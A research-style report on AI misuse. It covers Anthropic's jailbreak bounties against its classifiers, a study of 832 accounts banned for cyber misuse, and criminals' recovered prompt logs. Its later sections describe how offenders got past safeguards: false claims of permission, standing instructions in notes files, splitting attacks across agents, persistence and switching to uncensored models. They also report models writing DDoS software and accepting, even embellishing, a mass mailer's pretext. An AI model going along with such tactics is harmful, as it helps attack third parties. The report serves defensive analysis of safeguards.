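On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan launched a redesigned Arena with a $300,000 challenge, according to its *Latest News*. The prize pool is the largest so far, nearly twice that of 2025. Gray Swan says it wants to find a new generation of red teamers and open the activity to people of all backgrounds. If that works, the new contest will have a larger share of beginners than the old ones. Its average success rate could then fall even if the models are no harder to break, and comparing it with the 2025 figures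 would make the models look safer than they are.

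## Paid bounty hunters against Anthropic's classifiers

Through HackerOne, Anthropic pays people who find a universal jailbreak that gets its models to help with chemical or biological weapons. The top reward for a single jailbreak was $15,000 in the first programme and had reached $45,000 by early 2026, several times what Gray Swan's best-paid player earned in a month. These bounty hunters are the best-paid players so far, and Anthropic uses them as stand-ins for a determined person who wants help with a weapon.

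The bounty hunters' main obstacle is a pair of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that label text as harmful or harmless. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of rules (a "constitution") that permits some topics, such as school chemistry, and forbids others, such as buying restricted chemicals. They then had a model with no safety training write example conversations about both permitted and forbidden topics. A hunter has to get past the two classifiers as well as the model's own tendency to refuse.

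### Who took part in the first programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first programme, which ran for two months. About 800 people applied. The application asked about their jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the researchers invited people with high scores. They invited 405 people in all, including six they had found by other means.

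Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number did bounty work full time. The group included university professors, academic researchers and contractors with long experience of attacking language models. Sharma and colleagues chose people for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They don't list knowledge of chemistry or biology among the criteria.

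Only 183 of the 405 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that these people spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. They calibrated the estimate by paying 69 hunters $50 each to report their hours, and they warn that people may have overstated them. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour.

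### Ten questions and one method

The hunters received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had judged these questions safe to hand out. Each hunter had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all ten. The researchers made a checklist of key facts from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well on the checklist as that model's typical answer. The reward grew with the number of questions a hunter got passing answers to.

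Anthropic also told the hunters how the defences were built. For most of the programme, hunters could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

No hunter got the model to answer all ten questions. The hunters filed 113 reports, of which 85 remained after the researchers removed irrelevant and superseded ones. Nine reports met the pass mark on more than six questions. When the researchers raised the pass mark to require as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report met it on more than five, and the best hunter reached six by combining several reports. One report seemed to answer all ten, but its writer had benefited from a bug that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

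Many of the high-scoring answers would have been little use to a weapon maker. Hunters often reworded a dangerous question into a vaguer, harmless-sounding one, or got the model to write very long answers that were likely to match something on the grading checklist. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people attacked the marking scheme because it was the weakest part of the system.

They also replayed a tenth of the hunters' queries on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% passed. They think the hunters had probably changed the questions so much that even this model no longer gave the forbidden answer. Ordinary safety training lowered the figure to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers clearly blocked a great deal, but most of the attempts would have been little help in making a weapon even without them.

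Two other features of the programme limit what its result can prove. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so the hunters failed against a system that no company could sell. The test also counted hunters as failing unless they succeeded on all ten questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The nine reports that passed on seven or more questions support his point, at least at the lower pass mark.

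### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week. This time somebody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the research paper.

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By application | Open to anyone |
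| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | About 26 | About 11 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission after marking | Automatic grader during the attack |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The 339 participants appear to be the people who passed the first question, because Anthropic's results chart shows the same number for that level. Anyone who tried that question and never passed it is probably missing from the count.

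Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic classed another entrant's method as borderline because he had to feed the model parts of one answer and adapt his approach for other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but not with a single method that Anthropic accepted as universal. One of them, the HackAPrompt winner Valen Tagliabue, was the first to clear all the levels. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

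Several things changed between the two events, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The demonstration seems to have used newer classifiers, which raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. A filter that blocks far less has to let more doubtful requests through. Anthropic announced on the opening day that the new version was about as robust as the prototype, but it based that claim on automated tests with machine-generated attacks. People beat the new version within a week.

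The grader also helped participants by showing them during an attack whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas hunters in the earlier programme had to file a report and had one more try. Cash prizes may have helped too. Anthropic announced them two days after the demonstration opened, and all the successes came after that.

Luck could explain some of the difference. Even if the two systems had been equally hard to beat per hour of effort, there would have been about a 44% chance that a single universal jailbreak turned up in the demonstration and not in the bounty programme. Four entrants got every answer, whether with one method or several, and this is better evidence that the second system was easier to beat. It is also closer to what a weapons seeker would care about, since they would have no reason to mind how many methods it took.

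### Whom the hunters stand in for

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the classifiers are meant to stop individuals or small groups with modest resources and no expert training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic expects the work to take months and such people to need dozens of answers over weeks. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject without making the model less capable.

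Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, non-experts can't check scientific claims and so need a reliable source. Non-experts also need specific help with nearly every step. On this view, a jailbreak that works on two questions out of ten does little for a beginner.

The hunters have big advantages over such a person. Most had practised jailbreaking, and Anthropic gave them the questions, a description of the defences and a verdict on their answers. Anthropic points out that someone outside the programme could test an answer only by following its instructions, which is far slower and harder.

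Like contest players, hunters can fail as often as they like. The demonstration's participants held more than 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic says that in real use it could investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers.

That last advantage may be smaller than it sounds. In its February report, Anthropic says it has given less priority to reviewing past conversations for jailbreaks because the results were not actionable enough. It also says it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that hunters and outside testers reported. A weapons seeker who found a working method and told nobody might be able to keep using it for some time.

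In other respects a real weapons seeker could be better placed than a hunter, most importantly in knowing the subject. A trained chemist can tell a good answer from a bad one without a grader, and may need help with only one or two steps. In the first programme, hunters got an answer to the hardest question in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so what an attacker can get depends heavily on which parts they are missing. Someone with training might also be better at breaking a project into questions that look innocent. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to work, because it designed the classifiers to limit it.

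A weapons seeker also has more time than a bounty hunter. The average active hunter spent 26 hours on the task, and even a full-time hunter has other bounties to pursue, while the person Anthropic has in mind may spend months on a project. Most of that effort would go into laboratory work, though, and it is unclear how much would go into getting past Anthropic's classifiers when other companies' models are easier to jailbreak.

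Unlike a real attacker, a bounty hunter doesn't need an answer that works. A hunter gets paid for matching half a checklist and has little reason to go further, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone who wanted the weapon would find a vague answer useless and keep trying, but would also gain nothing from many of the reports that scored well. The bounty could therefore understate how persistent real attackers are and overstate how much they would gain.

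Applicants also had to score well on ethics, which screened out people who resembled real malicious users. The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report are a more direct source on such people, although they include only those Anthropic detected.

The hunters are therefore probably a severe test of what a beginner working alone could do. They are a weaker test of what a competent scientist who is fairly good at jailbreaking could do, because the programme did not set out to recruit such people. Anthropic says it is unsure how skilled the real threat actors are. Its other weapons scenario involves expert teams with moderate resources developing something new. In February it believed that its best model at the time could not yet help such teams much, so it had not designed the bounty around them.

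In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills, which treats these two kinds of expertise separately. One score measures how much the output would help people who already know the subject. Another measures how much skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other, which is the difficulty with using jailbreaking experts to represent weapons experts. A further score depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and drops to zero if a trusted person reports the technique and keeps it confidential.

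### How Anthropic uses bounties in 2026

By February 2026 the bounty had become a permanent programme with more than 100 active hunters a month. The hunters sign a non-disclosure agreement, get free access to a special version of the model, and try to extract answers to eight harmful biological questions. Anthropic monitors their attacks and can use them to train its defences. It runs a separate bounty on each new version of the classifiers before making a significant change to them.

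Anthropic also uses the programme as evidence about people who never take part. In the February report, it argues that if extensive red teaming finds only a few universal jailbreaks, a lone attacker is unlikely to find a good one. It adds that a black-market seller would need buyers who all kept the method secret and never claimed the reward themselves. This argument weakens if criminals pay more than $45,000, and Anthropic has hired firms to watch for such sales. At the time, it knew of no universal jailbreak that had circulated publicly since May 2025. Hunters and outside testers had privately reported some, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest.

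*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four rounds of this work, each against a different design. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
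| One classifier that reads the answer alongside the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a practical version of the design that nobody had beaten in the original programme. Hunters reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against it, about as long as the average hunter had spent in total in the original programme. The one universal jailbreak against the second design took 100 hours. Hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

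The trend is encouraging, but the numbers at the end of it are small. If the production version had been exactly as easy to break as the design before it, hunters would still have found no more than one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the rate for the oldest design, the chance would have been about 12%. (Both figures treat every attempt as an equal and independent chance of success, which is a simplification.)

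According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, the one with a zero in the last column, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than the small numbers, because the system had universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters did not find. The paid crowd is also not the strongest available attacker, and a well-funded group could presumably hire or train people like those experts.

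When counting attempts, Cunningham and colleagues excluded users if the classifiers blocked 5% or less of their queries, because some of these users might have joined for purposes other than red teaming. They also stopped giving out credits that people could spend on ordinary use of the model. Later rounds paid up to $35,000, with a 5% increase for each answer that reached three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail, to give hunters some reason to go beyond half that detail.

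Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* summarises the case for the release as more than 1,000 hours of outside red teaming and bounties that found no universal jailbreak. That is modest evidence on its own, because the public demonstration took about 3,700 hours to produce one.

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had got round its safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. At that point, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for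 Fable 5. The company also announced a new HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks, open to security researchers.

Bounties test how hard the classifiers are to beat, but an attacker may find a way to avoid them altogether. Anthropic exempts some approved users from the classifiers, and in February one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A weapons seeker who stole an exempt user's login would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic called this unlikely but not implausible.

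Anthropic's own mistakes can have the same effect. The first bounty programme exposed the bug that let text through after a flag, because that bug was in the system the hunters were attacking, but they had no way to find a gap elsewhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a gap, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as lasting eleven months.

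## What 832 banned accounts show about ordinary cyber misuse

Anthropic's bounties concern a rare kind of attacker, someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Hackers are more common, and Anthropic has studied enough of them to produce statistics. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

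The study of 832 banned accounts gives a better picture of everyday misuse than the case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which the company says "aren't typical misuse".

### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Someone who asked for a virus once and was banned the same day would have left too little detail for Guru and colleagues to analyse, so the sample probably overstates how much the typical offender does with the model.

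The sample is also a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. The company banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those bans presumably had nothing to do with hacking, since Anthropic also bans people for things like using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse may well have grown, but such a large jump probably also reflects changes in enforcement, so the number of bans is a poor guide to the number of offenders.

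Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. Mistakes are probably rarer among the 832 accounts, because the researchers looked at what each account had done.

Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched the methods in each summary to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattackers' tactics (aims, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims, such as sending a deceptive email). They made 13,873 matches, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

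ATT&CK's fixed list of known techniques makes it possible to compare hundreds of accounts, but it is poorly suited to finding anything new. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry. Yet Guru and colleagues point out that the list has no entry for an AI agent that runs several stages of an attack by itself, which they consider the most dangerous behaviour in the sample.

### What the account holders wanted

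Most of the account holders wanted help with preparing an attack:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities | 69% |
| – malware in particular | 67.3% |
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| – disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| – disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

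Few people used Claude to make decisions while inside someone else's network. Four tactics that come late in an attack, including stealing data and causing damage, together made up 8.7% of all observations.

The malware was mostly familiar. Verizon, an American telecoms company, used 11 months of the same data in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. For the median piece of AI-assisted malware work, 55 known malware examples already did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques people used to first get into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%, according to *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a summary of the report by the security company SOCRadar.

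In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), a security practitioner quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". That is reassuring for a company with good defences but less so for everyone else, because someone who could not write malware before gains a great deal from having even a common kind. Verizon also warned that its assessment might be out of date by publication, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The 832 banned accounts all date from before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

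These requests differ from most contest goals because the banned account holders mostly wanted working software. Much of what they asked for also has legitimate uses. Software companies disguise their code to stop rivals from copying it, and administrators routinely collect data from computers. Some of these people may therefore have needed only a pretext, or no trick at all, to get help.

The study can't settle how often they did, because Guru and colleagues give no figures for refusals.

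About 80% of the account holders misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Building malware with a coding agent also differs from a contest in which one forbidden answer is enough to win, because the person makes a long series of requests, tests the results and asks for corrections. A refusal partway through may set them back very little if they can rephrase the request or write that step themselves.

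### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- *Threat* (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's intent is, how technically skilled they are, how they try to avoid detection, and any signals from threat intelligence.
- *Vulnerability* (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could help with the harm and which interface the person used. Claude Code and the API, through which other software can use the model, earn the most points because they make it easier to automate an attack.
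- *Impact* (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. Suppose somebody with obvious criminal intent builds working malware, and investigators find no sign that anyone has used it. The case scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact. Multiplying the scores would give a risk of zero, but adding them gives 60 out of 100, so the case gets attention before there is a victim.

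Because the score is a sum, a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or was likely to, or even that the user was malicious. One of the researchers' examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a dangerous tool. They want such a case to score well above zero, which makes sense for a company deciding what to investigate. But this is a problem for comparing players with malicious users, because the score mixes what people intended with what they happened to make.

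### The accounts that scored highest

Only 54 of the 832 account holders used Claude for *lateral movement*, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered. But this was the strongest marker of a high score. Those 54 averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Other hands-on work inside a network, such as stealing stored passwords, was three to five times as common among the highest scorers as in the whole sample. Phishing was about equally common among high and low scorers.

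People who use AI inside a victim's network are plausibly more dangerous than people who only use it to write code beforehand. But part of this result may come from how Guru and colleagues built the score. They describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight, so people who did it would score higher almost by definition. The gap is also modest, at about ten points on a 100-point scale.

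In the study's most quoted result, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

According to Munera, less than 1% of the 793 threat actors in Verizon's version of the data were at high or critical risk, so the increase in "medium or above" ratings must have been almost entirely from low to medium.

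A fairly small change in behaviour can also move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (a guess, for illustration), a rise of about six points in the average would increase the share above the threshold from 33% to 56%.

Several things could have raised scores a little. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score also depends on how much the model could help, so it would tend to rise as Anthropic released better models, even if people kept asking for the same things. That would be a real increase in risk, but not a change in the people making the requests.

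What people asked for changed somewhat between the two halves of the year. Observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and those of automated data theft by 6.2%, while those of developing capabilities fell by 12% and those of phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this a subtle shift and found that the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The data fit a gradual move towards work inside networks, but they are weak evidence for a sudden one.

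### Why skill was a poor guide to risk

In this sample, account holders' technical skill was barely related to the number of techniques they used, although security teams often judge attackers by both. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company attributes this to AI now doing highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

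That is probably part of the answer, but the study counted only the techniques people used Claude for. Experts don't need to ask about things they already know, so the most skilled people may have used many more techniques than the study could count. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

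Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled people scored higher on the rest of the threat score, leaving skill out of that score to avoid comparing it partly with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). If both measures followed bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts would also have the higher score on everything else about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

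The true correlation could be stronger than 0.28. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, including whether the tools were custom-made. When Claude has written much of the code, it is hard to separate the user's skill from the model's. The grade may also be too low for an expert who types short, lazy instructions, or too high for a beginner who pastes in someone else's. Such errors usually weaken a correlation. For example, if Claude's grades correlated with real skill at 0.6 and the errors were random, the true correlation would be about 0.47.

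There is also a bias in the other direction, because the skill grade and much of the rest of the score come from the same records. An account with a long and vivid history could score well on both for that reason alone.

More importantly, the sample covers only people whom one company caught, which probably leaves out many of the most skilled. Some of them may prefer open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers with no account to ban. If the most skilled and dangerous users are missing from the sample, skill would look less important than it is.

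Still, unskilled people clearly do use AI for serious hacking tasks, and evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks, based on logs that Cisco's Talos group recovered.

### Comparing players and criminals by skill

People who rely on contest results often assume that a model that resists skilled players will also resist ordinary criminals, because the players are a harder test.

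The 832 accounts can't confirm or refute this, because Claude's grades mostly measure hacking skill, not skill at getting a model to comply. The most dangerous account holder in Anthropic's sample might do badly in the Arena, just as an experienced hacker struggled at DEF CON. So it makes little sense to compare the skill of contest players and criminals without specifying which skill.

The accounts weaken the idea that only expert attackers matter. If beginners with a coding agent can attempt nearly as many techniques as experts, a contest's results for its weaker players deserve as much attention as those for the winners. Organisers mostly publish the overall success rate and the names of the top players. A more useful measure would be how far a player with no security background gets in an afternoon.

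It would also help to match players and criminals by task. A contest that represented these account holders would give players a coding agent and a practice network and score them on how much of an attack they completed. Capture-the-flag contests come closer to this than chatbot contests do, since players must get hold of something real to succeed. But in the ones described so far, players attack the AI itself, whereas the banned account holders used it as a tool to attack other people.

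## Prompt logs recovered from criminals' computers

Guru and colleagues counted what 832 people used Claude for, but published little on how those people got it to help. Learning that requires the conversations, which AI coding tools save on the computer where they run, and criminals can be careless with their files. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat research group, published a study of logs it had recovered from hackers and fraudsters. These logs are the closest available match to the transcripts that contests collect, except that most of the people in them meant to use what the model gave them.

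### How Talos got the logs

The logs come from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

Talos sorted the activity into three groups: using AI to write malicious code, using it to run a criminal operation on a larger scale, and using it to hunt for security flaws, supposedly for bug bounties or paying clients. Talos often couldn't tell whether the people hunting for flaws were honest, and at least one seems to have been a legitimate researcher working within the rules of a real bounty programme.

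The method over-represents careless offenders, because it misses anyone who deleted the logs or kept them on a well-protected machine. Talos also chose its cases to show a range of activity and doesn't say how many logs or people it studied, so readers can't turn its statement that "most" of them got round the safeguards into a percentage.

A second set of logs came from a careless attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he had copied his AI tools onto somebody else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of security researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. In one, he had asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which included his full name.

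His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and he kept other stolen copies in archives. Talos likewise suspects that some of its offenders used companies' AI accounts without permission. Banning a stolen account does little to stop the thief, who can switch to another.

### A false claim of permission

Talos found that users in the logs usually claimed to be allowed to do what they were asking, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. One of the most common claims was that the user owned the targeted computers. Other users said they were taking part in a contest or a bug bounty. In many cases the model complied without proof, and Talos saw this across companies and tools.

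The OALABS logs come closer to giving a rate. They show about one policy violation for every 100 sessions, with nine for Claude and one for Codex, though this count may leave out objections that the models made in ordinary replies. The attacker got past most of the blocks by rewording his request. Most blocks came when he wanted to make money from stolen data, which doesn't fit the story of an authorised security test, but even then he eventually got a list of suggestions.

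Talos concludes that the safeguards "did not provide much protection", which is a little stronger than its own cases support. When inexperienced bug hunters asked for attacks on companies' systems, the model often demanded proof of authorisation. It also refused to run an exploit against a live website and build a form for stealing passwords for a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, whose 64 sessions may include some honest consultancy work. In other sessions, he merely said that a site was his, and the model attacked its logins. Such inconsistent safeguards will stop some requests, but they also give people a good reason to try again.

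The bounty hunters who attacked Anthropic's classifiers had a much harder time, mainly because they were asking about weapons, and few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on those. Talos's offenders mostly wanted code and security testing, which professionals also ask for every day and may describe in the same words. Biasini said in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that he found it hard to see how to support those professionals while keeping criminals out.

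The OALABS researchers think refusing more requests would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a less restrictive model. Anthropic's answer is to check who is asking. According to Guru and colleagues, the company now requires verification for riskier security work that could serve attackers or defenders, and its most capable models block plainly criminal work, such as developing ransomware, as the request comes in. Verification directly addresses false claims of permission, though someone using a stolen verified account might still get through.

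### Splitting the work and wording it neutrally

Some offenders split a project into pieces across several sessions and files, so that no single request looked dangerous. A contest judge who sees one conversation at a time would find nothing to score in most of those pieces.

Others wrote standing instructions in the notes that many AI tools can keep for the model to read at the start of every session. A fraudster whom Talos believes to be Russian or a Russian speaker was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. He told the model in his notes that he had permission for all his targets and that it should not question his motives, so he didn't have to argue the point each session.

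The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus combined several of these methods. They divided an attack among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow role and none with the whole plan, and wrote the instructions in neutral language that did not mention attacking anyone. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* treats this as the clearest example of splitting up work. Talos saw no sophisticated encoding, but the attack took considerable planning, so some of the offenders it studied were far from naive.

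Persistence alone can also get past a model's refusals. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes an attacker who targeted Mexican government systems from late December 2025. Claude refused at first, citing its safety policies, but he kept changing his story until it cooperated. He took about 150 gigabytes of data.

Cisco's tests suggest that attacks work better when spread over a conversation. 田渕 (2026) interviewed Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, for *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM*, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted about 98% of single-message attacks but 88.8% of those spread over a conversation, so its failure rate rose from about 2% to 11%. A Gemini model resisted only 73.3% of the longer attacks. Contests that allow one message per attempt, such as the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues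 analysed, don't give players this advantage.

Criminal forums give a rather different picture. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of forum posts and found 97,895 threads about AI started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of the researchers read a sample of about 3,200, and they later extended the search to July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. By 2026 the methods were more elaborate, and one needed several tools and two companies' models. Hughes and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for newcomers.

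Both accounts could be right, because they cover people at different stages. Someone whose first excuse works on a model has no reason to ask a forum for help, so the forums probably attract people whom the models have refused. Talos's logs come more from people who got far enough to leave something worth analysing. The forum users may also have been making requests that are harder to pass off as legitimate work. Many didn't need a jailbreak, because Hughes and colleagues found that experienced coders mostly used AI for generic programming, much as they had used search engines and question-and-answer sites before.

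Some forum users regard jailbreaking as social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people. A player at DEF CON had made much the same comparison. One forum user recommended starting with harmless questions and moving gradually towards the forbidden subject.

### The operator with nearly 2,000 Android TVs

One of the offenders Talos studied wanted software for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many devices until it stops working. He first told the model that he had built DDoS protection for his home network and wanted to test it. The model asked about the target, accepted his answers and wrote the software.

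He did not seem to understand programming very well, and his questions showed that he didn't know how the finished product worked. He soon complained that devices weren't connecting properly and that the program was too big, and shortly afterwards he mentioned Android TVs for the first time. He then asked for changes in a few words at a time, including removing the login step.

The model then began to refuse, probably because of the number of devices starting to connect. He had nearly 2,000. He insisted that they were his own virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the traffic was simulated. He argued for a long time and the model kept refusing, but it had already given him the basic software.

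A contest that counted each message as an attempt would record a long run of failures and a low success rate for him. But he had obtained what he most needed before the failures began, and the model could not retract it.

The refusals had some effect because he couldn't repair or extend the software himself and had to argue with the model over every fix. They would have hindered a better programmer much less.

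His motive was probably money. Talos says he could have started selling attacks if he had got the model to comply, but it doesn't report that he attacked anyone. Talos also thinks he already controlled the televisions, probably without AI's help, and that the AI gave him a way to direct them. That is a smaller uplift than helping him acquire them, which is how it sounds when Infosecurity Magazine describes him as "eventually controlling" them.

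### A bulk mailer who argued about the law

The second case concerns a man who knew a great deal about email. He had tens of millions of records, sorted by type of audience, and wanted to know which addresses were still in use. His system sent each person a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy and counted an address as active if the notice was delivered. An invisible image in each message recorded whether the recipient opened it. Addresses confirmed this way became more valuable for later campaigns.

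AI did nearly all the engineering. The operator described the result he wanted, often in a few words, and left the AI to inspect the server, choose a method and make the changes. Talos rates him as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but a novice-to-intermediate developer.

He also asked the model about the law. It replied that cleaning up a company's own mailing list was different from writing to people who had never signed up, and called his plan "phishing-adjacent". When he disputed this, it conceded the general point but still called the subject lines deceptive. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to about 50 million former users of his own website. The model now called the subject lines accurate and said that "the ethical question evaporates".

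The model even supplied an excuse he had not thought of, suggesting that the names of unrelated companies on some of the datasets were just labels staff had given to batches of exported data. Elsewhere in the logs, he described these datasets as separate audiences from third parties, including 20 million shoppers. Talos also found that the old website had a reputation for collecting its users' address books and sending invitations to everyone in them. The model could have noticed the contradiction in the data, but it accepted what he said.

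It is hard to imagine this as a contest challenge. A judge looking at the message alone would not call it a successful attack, because a privacy notice is not forbidden text. The harm came from sending it to millions of strangers under a false pretext. Whether the notice was acceptable depended on where the addresses came from, which the model couldn't check for certain.

His measure of success was also much less reliable than a contest judge's verdict. He relied on delivery statistics from the system the AI had built, which were often wrong. One report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which he rightly found implausible. The digital signatures that help prove where an email came from failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit how much of his mail it accepted. He repeatedly asked the model to find out what had gone wrong, and much of its work was fixing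 problems it had caused.

He hoped to use the list to make a mobile game famous. The model wrote a series of messages that played on a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and later drafts included made-up claims about how many people had already joined. The logs don't show whether he sent any of them. Like the owner of the televisions, he was patient, and he put far more effort into getting the system to work than into getting the model to agree.

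### Moving to an uncensored model

An offender who can't persuade one model to help can switch to another. One Spanish speaker in Talos's collection had given an AI agent the persona of a criminal hacker and was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. When his model refused, he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. After some guided testing, he let it work through a list of targets on its own. In at least one case it copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

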